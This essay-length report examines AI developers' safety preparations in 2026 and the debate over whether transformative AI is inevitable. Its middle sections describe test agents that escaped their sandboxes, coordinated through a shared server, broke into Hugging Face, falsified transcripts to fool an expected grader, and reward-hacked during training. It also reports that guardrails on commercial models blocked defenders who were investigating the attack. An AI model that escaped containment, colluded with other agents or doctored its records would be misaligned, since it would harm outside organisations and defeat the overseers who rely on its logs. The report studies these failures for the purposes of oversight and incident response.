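A company can reasonably rehearse for the political consequences of a disaster, but this doesn't help it contain one. An exercise about Congress wouldn't reveal that nobody is watching a particular training run, or that the engineer on duty doesn't know how to shut it down. OpenAI does have an incident response plan, and its governance framework describes how staff would assess a report, investigate the cause, contain the damage and notify the authorities. The companies have not published the results of their exercises, so outsiders can't tell whether these plans would work or are closer to what Clarke called fantasy documents.

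### Grades for the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the Summer 2026 edition, published on 7 July, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index's reviewers also found that companies had abandoned earlier promises to pause if they came close to dangerous capabilities.

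gcoleman86 describes this as the industry grading itself, which is wrong. The institute recruits outside experts to do the grading. In the 2025 editions they judged the companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. One area was existential safety, which covers a company's plans for preventing the AI it is trying to build from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In the summer 2025 edition no company scored higher than a D in that area, including those with the best overall grades.

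The institute campaigns as well as examining companies, and its president, Max Tegmark, has publicly criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. A company might object to the review on those grounds. But the reviewers' main finding about promises to pause matches what Anthropic did in February, and anyone can check it by comparing the two versions of Anthropic's policy.

A more serious problem is that outside reviewers mostly see what companies choose to disclose. A developer could raise its grade by publishing a better document without changing how it trains models. Another might get no credit for good security because it can't describe it without helping thieves. An overall grade can also hide weakness in one area behind strength in another. A company with excellent published policies but no workable plan for superintelligence could receive the highest grade.

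## How the developers' preparations held up in 2026

Reviewers can grade a plan without finding out whether anyone would follow it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did badly at noticing what the agents were doing and containing them, but once it knew what had happened, it did fairly well at stopping them and dealing with the consequences.

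### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. The agents in this incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden data, called a flag, from the program it is attacking. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure everything the models could do. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

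Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but their sandboxes shared a server that supplied software, which the agents turned into a message board and then into a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get into the machines that serve the company's customers. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

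Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also divided up the work, with one agent sending about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent.

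OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce any flag. Their reasoning showed, however, that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check that the agents were trying to evade.

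That expectation gave the agents a reason to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both could be true if the agents changed a different record from the one the monitors read, but a developer that relies on reading transcripts needs every such attempt to fail.

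OpenAI later found the beginnings of this behaviour in its training records. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original and copied it. The agent received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In a July post about a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

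Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, although the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and gained the ability to change its private source code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the agents had hacked four other services, but OpenAI's technical report eight days later described attacks on Hugging Face and one other service, and more limited access to others.

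### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access.

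On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server, and an alert went off the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The test continued until 4 July, when the server failed under the agents' traffic.

On 5 July responders recognised that agents had taken over the server and disconnected it. They built a replacement with tighter access, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the replacement server came online.

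Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off an alert. By then, agents had been reaching the internet from the rebuilt system for 11 days. The attack on OpenAI was unrelated to the one on Hugging Face, but staff investigating it found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. After the two companies compared evidence, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging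 Face. It told the public on 21 July.

Better detectors would have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But on 27 June a detector worked, and the people who reviewed its findings let the test continue. They needed a rule that agents communicating between sandboxes must be stopped, so that the decision didn't depend on whether the person on call found the communication alarming. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to add triggers for this kind of behaviour to its incident response plan and to settle who can pause work.

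The safeguards were also weaker than they needed to be. According to OpenAI's August account, its monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on its main training runs, and didn't cover every test in which a model could use tools. After the attack, OpenAI tried giving agents the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents use, which cut their tendency to attack off-limits infrastructure by more than 99% in preliminary experiments. Adding those instructions to a test of maximum ability might spoil the measurement, but OpenAI could have avoided that problem by using a background monitor that stopped an agent only when it left its sandbox.

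### How long the responses took

Other incidents took longer to come to light. On 18 June an AI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

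The table counts days from the start of each incident, where the dates are known.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's software server | 26 June | Alert after 1 day; staff recognise the takeover after 9 | Maker of the server software told after 10 days | Server disconnected after 9 days and replaced after 10; agents back online 2 days later |
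| Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert after 8 days; staff make the connection after 9 | Hugging Face told after 9 days, the public after 10 | Test stopped after 9 days; last known version of the research model's family shut down after 18 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | — | Government told after 84 days | — |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | — | 30 July, at least 3 months after the earliest | Some tests and training paused for several weeks |
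| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | Same day | Within 5 days | Training restarted after 11 days |

Most of OpenAI's delay over Hugging Face came before it noticed anything. After the alert, it took one day to identify the victim and another to tell the public. The 84 days in the Medicare case are more worrying, because a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or check what the intruder read. Hugging Face's security staff were good enough to find the attack themselves. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations may not have noticed the activity themselves.

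AI developers' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, because the models' guardrails did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. Developers could arrange such access for likely victims in advance, since victims will need it within hours of an attack.

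### What the developers stopped, and for how long

After 20 July OpenAI stopped its models quickly, though not completely at first. Within hours staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They then blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

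#### The August pause

OpenAI also paused work on other models, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then suspended reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training based on scores) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

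OpenAI largely improvised this pause. It had no safeguards ready for the Critical level, so it wrote new security requirements in the weeks after the pause began. It restarted each piece of work once it met those requirements, beginning with safety research. OpenAI said the effort had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, suspended its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. This too looks like a reaction to events, since it came after Anthropic found its own models breaking into other organisations.

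#### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI already had its 30-minute rule for pausing the activity behind a serious alert, but it paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had planned how to stop one run, but it seems to have decided on the wider pause in response to the incident.

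That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models. It announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before restarting, it had teams of its own agents try to break out. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it then said the tests had found no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out that agents could do so with more effort.

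The biggest change is that OpenAI now trains these models offline. They practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains. This is more robust than fixing vulnerabilities one at a time, because a model that escapes its sandbox should still have no connection to the outside world. Offline training wouldn't protect against a model that behaves well offline and badly after release.

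OpenAI also seems to be raising the standard for continuing a run. Three days before the restart, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, and was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

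By 18 November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably more important, because a 35-second switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when nobody gave the order to stop.

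#### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In mid-November OpenAI was still citing the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

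OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is better evidence of readiness than the pauses are. OpenAI tested the model before release and held it back because it disliked the result, which is how its published process is supposed to work. The decision was probably easier to bear, though, because OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. Holding back that model's successor will become harder if a competitor releases something clearly better than GPT-6 Astra.

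### Unready, or learning while the harm is limited

In July OpenAI wasn't ready for the models it was testing. It had weeks of warnings, its first repair failed within two days, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew about it. People disagree about what the rest of the year shows. A pessimist would point out that a model escaped again in September, after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards, and that OpenAI's own agents then found more holes. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

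An optimist would answer that developers are learning from their mistakes. OpenAI took eight days to notice anything wrong after the attack on Hugging Face began, but it caught the September escape the same day. It looked for weaknesses before restarting training and published much of what went wrong. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The worst known results were stolen data, compromised machines and a great deal of work for security staff, so if developers have to make mistakes, they should make them at this stage.

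OpenAI did little to limit the harm at Hugging Face, which weakens the optimistic reading. The agents had administrator access and could have changed private source code. They were mostly trying to get a better score on a test, and METR's account doesn't suggest that they were trying to damage the company. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more damage in the week before OpenAI noticed. The small amount of damage is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate.

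But the optimist is right that detection matters more than any single escape. The September result is encouraging, although the model got only limited access, and two incidents of such different sizes can't establish a trend.

Counting incidents wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose OpenAI finds 50 escapes in a million agent runs this year and 80 in a million next year. The agents may have become worse, or the monitors may have become better at finding escapes. OpenAI could tell the difference by running next year's monitor over this year's records. If it found 200 escapes in the old records, the drop from 200 to 80 would mean the agents had improved.

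The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Logs would make it possible to see whether the same causes recur. The September configuration error might be a new kind of mistake or one that the July repairs should have prevented, and knowing which would help a lot in judging whether OpenAI is learning.

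Investigators would also need to examine the people involved. OpenAI set the scope of METR's August investigation, which did not cover the company's own response. METR could therefore study why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, although METR said that no removal affected its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and it said this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air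 crashes, with a law to require it if companies refuse.

The best test would be an unannounced escape drill, run by an outside team with a model more capable than Astra. If OpenAI passed several of these drills as its models improved, the optimistic reading would be much more convincing, but the pessimists would have the better case if another victim discovered the next escape before OpenAI did.

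## Whether transformative AI is inevitable, and what follows if it is

An escape drill takes staff time and computing power, and a developer would have little reason to run one if the outcome were going to be the same anyway. Some people argue that transformative AI will come whatever anyone does, so there is no point in losing sleep over it. Their advice could be bad even if their forecast is right.

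### Why people think it is inevitable

People call AI inevitable for several reasons, and each needs different evidence. Some think technology follows its own course. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a blog post titled "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago interprets the post as saying that people who can't stop those building AI might as well join them. He rejects this and thinks people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

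Simultaneous inventions give the view some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would almost certainly have had telephones without Bell. But both men were trying to improve the telegraph, which was already big business. Their story shows that an inventor is replaceable when several people are pursuing the same goal, but not that anyone would have invented the telephone if people had not wanted it or had tried to stop it.

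Others think competition forces people to adopt new technology. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Scholars mostly used the term as an insult, but Dafoe argued that they and the determinists could both be right at different scales. People visibly choose what to build in a single workshop or ministry, but over centuries and across many societies, groups that adopt a useful technology outcompete groups that don't, so the choices that survive look much alike. Ten years later he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

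Japan's rulers under the Tokugawa shoguns were able to keep firearms rare for about 250 years because no well-armed rival came near. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly. Dafoe's mechanism explains why the policy ended, but it took about two and a half centuries to take effect.

The most modest version of the inevitability claim is that someone will eventually build transformative AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea a precise form in 2014 as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. The conjecture gives no date, and the condition that development continues is a substantial one.

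### Amodei's reasons

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. The essay calls the passage ahead "turbulent and inevitable". It describes the recipe for powerful AI as so simple that the systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power. Amodei thinks their creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps once they had learned to control fire. He argues that if one company doesn't build them, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He can't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is worth so much and there is no way to enforce a deal. He therefore calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially,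 "fundamentally untenable".

He has a strong case about a single company, since its rivals would reach the same point within months if it gave up. But the rest of his argument concerns what governments are willing to agree to. He may well be right about that, but it is a judgement about diplomacy, and a much weaker claim than saying that all the governments and companies together could not stop if they wanted to. They could stop, because nobody has to buy the chips, build the data centres or pay for the electricity.

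Amodei's own proposal also depends on people having some control. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks would slow them down for a few years. The democracies could then use that lead to build powerful AI more carefully. If this would work, when an authoritarian country gets powerful AI depends partly on a trade policy that other governments can adopt or drop. Amodei calls the result only a "slight moderation" in AI development, but a few years is a long time for a technology that he thinks could be one or two years away.

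### Technologies that people have held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cases in which people seem to have left a valuable technology unused, or developed it much more slowly than they could have, which suggests that technology does not simply follow its own course. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without a treaty between them, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

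Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people usually think.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected many more examples. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people at the time often thought these technologies were inevitable too. States have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for instance, and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Maas's longlist has about 160 candidate cases,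 though he says many need much more investigation.

People abandon technologies for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft are dangerous but also expensive, and a government that cancels one to save money has not shown that it could resist a profitable technology.

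AI Impacts has looked for harder cases through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it would do to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three such cases. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

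| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests that grew into national movements, and political decisions after accidents |
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed the necessary experiments |
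| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards that get the blame for harm but no credit for speed |

#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power spread around the world from the 1950s, and the cost per kilowatt at first fell in the usual way, by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes how this reversed around 1970. Public opposition and stricter rules made American plants more expensive to build, eventually by a factor of ten. Utilities therefore built fewer, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. Costs rose in France too, but much more gradually.

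Accidents then increased opposition to nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. Korzekwa doesn't consider all this a success. He thinks the American safety regime is badly mistaken, and the estimates in the table include thousands of deaths that might have been avoided if nuclear plants had replaced dirtier ones.

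Some of this could happen with AI. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres, which, like nuclear reactors, are hard to hide. Restrictions on selling AI would also slow its development, because developers pay for training with money from sales and from investors who expect sales. And a bad enough accident could turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl turned Italians against reactors.

But a country that gives up nuclear power can buy electricity from its neighbours, as Italy has done extensively from France, and at worst it pays more. By contrast, a government might fear that it would lose a war without transformative AI, which is the kind of pressure Dafoe had in mind. AI would also be harder to inspect. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine.

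Preventing transformative AI would also require a different kind of success from limiting nuclear power. Italy and Germany limited the number of reactors in a world that already had hundreds, which is worth doing if two plants carry about twice the risk of one. But a single AI system might endanger everybody, so people who want to prevent transformative AI would have to keep the number at zero everywhere, which opponents of nuclear power never had to do.

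#### Geoengineering

Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible benefit. Dozens of governments could each pay for this without help, but none has done it.

Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, and for about three decades most climate researchers treated it as taboo. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a much-cited paper on it, and within two years the annual number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Even then, small campaign groups stopped outdoor experiments. One objection was that nobody had shown the method to be safe, but this was hard to show without experiments.

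Here people held back an entire technology worldwide without a treaty. They could do so because the field was tiny and a few respected scientists could decide what was acceptable to study. AI has far too many researchers for that, and many have already built their careers on it. Something similar might still work for a narrow, unpopular line of AI research that few people have started on. The taboo was also fragile, since publications took off after one eminent scientist broke it.

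The trillions also overstate the incentive. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone else, and the worst damage from climate change lies in the future. Korzekwa thinks this uncertainty about who would have gained is the main reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge for their product now, and he expects them to keep more of its value than reactor builders could.

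#### How much the cases prove

These cases refute the idea that people build whatever is possible and valuable. They are weaker evidence about what people do under competition, because technologies that give their owners a quick and private advantage are the hardest to give up. Maas notes that several conditions that helped people abandon technologies in the past are missing or weaker in AI. Many of the abandoned projects would have taken a long time to produce any benefit, with no guarantee of success and nothing to sell in the meantime, and a single institution could often cancel them.

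The existing lists also can't show how often restraint works, because Grace, Maas and AI Impacts all looked for technologies that people had held back. A researcher would need a list of every technology that people seriously tried to hold back, including those that went ahead anyway. Maas fairly replies that successful restraint is easily forgotten. Weapons that armies used are well known, while those that a committee rejected appear only in footnotes, if anyone recorded them at all. The existing lists could therefore make restraint look either easier or harder than it is.

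### "It will come" and "it will come soon"

Even if Bostrom's conjecture is true and transformative AI will arrive eventually, it could arrive in 2028 or in 2090. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often overlook this, reasoning that if they can't delay it forever, they might as well not delay it at all. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that if the most careful companies backed off, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

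Grace replies that a one-year delay would be worthwhile. Safety researchers would have another year to work. Governments that can't cooperate now might be able to after an election or a change in their relations, and public opinion can change very quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. A delay of one year could therefore lead to another. She also suspects that a serious effort could delay AI by more than a year or two, because regulation and public distaste have held back other technologies for much longer.

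Delay can also do harm. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones catch up. Some safety research may also be much more productive on the most advanced models, in which case a developer with a limited ability to pause should save it until the danger is close. Grace accepts that both could be true. But these are objections about who should slow down and when, and they assume that the arrival date of transformative AI can be changed.

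Amodei doesn't claim that transformative AI is inevitable. He writes that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off, and that the trend behind his forecast may not continue. Anthropic's postponement of its next model showed that a single developer can change its own timetable by at least a few weeks. All developers and their governments could change the overall timetable by years if they agreed to, though nobody has shown that they would.

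### Roon's advice not to worry

In early 2024 an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon wrote that almost nothing needed to change for AGI to arrive. He said it would still happen if he, Sam Altman and half his colleagues dropped dead. He called worrying about when it would arrive "idle anxiety" and said people would do better to worry about whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them. He also said that if he felt no control over AGI, nobody else should. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the debate that followed.

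A reader of Zvi's post noticed that the word "half" matters. Roon may have meant that rivals would build AGI without OpenAI, or that OpenAI was already so close that the remaining half could finish building it. Neither reading supports his claim about control. If ten people are pushing a car, it will keep rolling if any one of them lets go, but not if they all do.

Several replies made this point. PauseAI, a campaign group, answered that AGI requires hordes of engineers on million-dollar salaries and an unrestricted supply of the world's most complex hardware. Another critic thought that fewer than 200 people were irreplaceable and that any one of them could affect the timing. That was probably an exaggeration even then, and it would be harder to defend now that several companies are so close together. Tolga Bilge agreed that OpenAI couldn't stop AGI by itself, because a less responsible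 company would take its place, and concluded that governments had to step in.

Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, thanked roon for his honesty and said that people now had to do something about it. He then criticised roon's motives. Leahy thought that many clever people in San Francisco had given up their power to act to avoid feeling anxious, and that they cared more about avoiding pain than about doing good. Roon said the post had "kinda cooked" him. But when someone pointed out that Leahy had never shown roon to be wrong about AGI, Leahy agreed. He had been attacking what he saw as a defence mechanism, and a belief that comforts someone may still be true.

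Roon's later posts were much milder. He told Leahy that he was obviously not powerless and should do what he could for his cause. Roon thought most people have no idea whether AGI will bring ruin and gain nothing by brooding on it, so they should find their duty and do it without fretting about the outcome. He also said that when a model's deployment had worried him, he had gone to OpenAI's leaders to try to influence them, so he evidently thought preparation could make a difference.

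Zvi agreed that it is sensible not to worry about things you can't affect, but he thought it was wrong to say that nobody can affect them. He also agreed that people committed to a great task can't reconsider the decision every morning. But he thought they have to reconsider it when they learn something important, and that this applies far more to building AGI than to a marriage. Leahy made a related complaint that a person can call almost anything a duty. Even an engineer who does his duty without worrying about the outcome has to think about outcomes when he decides whether his duty is to train the next model or to delay it.

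### The lazy argument

Roon's original post resembles an argument that Greek philosophers were discussing more than two thousand years ago. They called it the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC. Suppose you are ill:

1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
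2. If fate has settled that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled it one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, firmly believed in fate, so he couldn't deny the third step. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". Suppose Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic Games. It doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. If he is fated to wrestle, he is also fated to have an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The call is then part of how your recovery comes about, and staying in bed may likewise be part of how a fated death comes about.

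So a settled future is no reason to be idle. To show that calling a doctor is pointless, you would have to show that your recovery doesn't depend on doctors. That is sometimes true, as with a cold or an untreatable cancer, but you learn it by studying the disease rather than by thinking about fate.

The same holds for AI. One employee's resignation may make as little difference as calling a doctor for a cold, since AGI will arrive on about the same day regardless. But whether a test model breaks into another company's computers clearly depends on what staff do. If the attack on Hugging Face was fated, it was also fated that OpenAI's staff would let the test continue after an alert.

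Chrysippus's answer doesn't establish that the doctor is any good. Similarly, fatalism about preparation could still be true if every safeguard were useless. Its defenders would need evidence that safeguards don't work, and the certainty that transformative AI is coming would not show that.

### What certainty does to the value of preparing

A little arithmetic makes the mistake easier to see. Leaving aside its cost,

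value of preparing = chance that transformative AI arrives × harm that preparation averts if it does

Suppose a set of safeguards would cost $4 billion and would avert $6 billion of harm if transformative AI arrived. If the chance of arrival is 50%, the safeguards are worth $3 billion on average, which is less than they cost. If arrival is certain, they are worth the full $6 billion, and the developer should build them. Preparing is more valuable when arrival is more likely, so someone arguing against it would do better to claim that transformative AI will probably never come than that it is inevitable.

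The doubling applies only to work that is useless without transformative AI. Better security would also protect a developer from ordinary thieves, and that part of its value doesn't depend on how likely transformative AI is.

By contrast, a campaign to prevent transformative AI is worth the amount by which it lowers the chance of arrival, multiplied by the net harm that arrival would do. If the net harm would be $20 billion and a campaign could cut the chance from 50% to 40%, the campaign is worth $2 billion. If nothing anyone does can change the chance, it is worth nothing. Somebody who comes to believe that transformative AI is inevitable therefore has a good reason to move money from prevention to preparation.

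Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive should check what that certainty depends on. A forecaster who puts the chance at 100% may be assuming that developers and governments will go on as they are, in which case a campaign that changed their behaviour could still lower the chance. Prevention is worthless only if the stronger claim is true, that AI will come whatever anyone does.

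Delay can be valuable even if transformative AI is inevitable, provided that the date isn't fixed. Suppose that the safeguards will be only half finished when it arrives, and will therefore avert only $2 billion of harm. A delay long enough to finish them is worth another $4 billion if arrival is certain, and $2 billion if the chance of arrival is 50%.

People who tell developers not to prepare could make a better case by arguing that transformative AI will arrive soon than by arguing that it is certain to arrive. If it were certain to arrive next month, the same safeguards might be barely started and avert only $1 billion of harm. Preparing would then be worth less than it was with a 50% chance of arrival and time to finish. A developer in that position should drop the eighteen-month project and do whatever it can finish in four weeks, such as writing a rule for when staff must halt a test.

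## How a belief in inevitability changes safety effort

A developer that thinks transformative AI is inevitable has more reason to prepare for it, but people who believe this don't always prepare. Some conclude that they may as well build it themselves. Others cut corners to build it first, stop taking precautions, or lose hope.

### If we don't build it, somebody else will

If others will build transformative AI anyway, a company that refuses to build it changes very little, so taking part looks harmless. If the company is more careful than its rivals, taking part may even look like a duty. This is the replaceability argument, and it depends on another developer being ready to replace any company that drops out.

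In 2023 Anthropic published an explanation of why it existed. It thought transformative AI might start to arrive within a decade and wasn't confident this would go well. It argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models, because large models differ in kind from small ones and some problems might appear only in very advanced systems. It also argued that the most careful researchers would make much slower progress if they stayed far behind.

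Anthropic's argument depends on something like the premise that others would build such models anyway, though Anthropic didn't say so outright. If nobody else were going to build them, Anthropic would be creating the danger it wanted to study. Amodei has since stated the premise explicitly.

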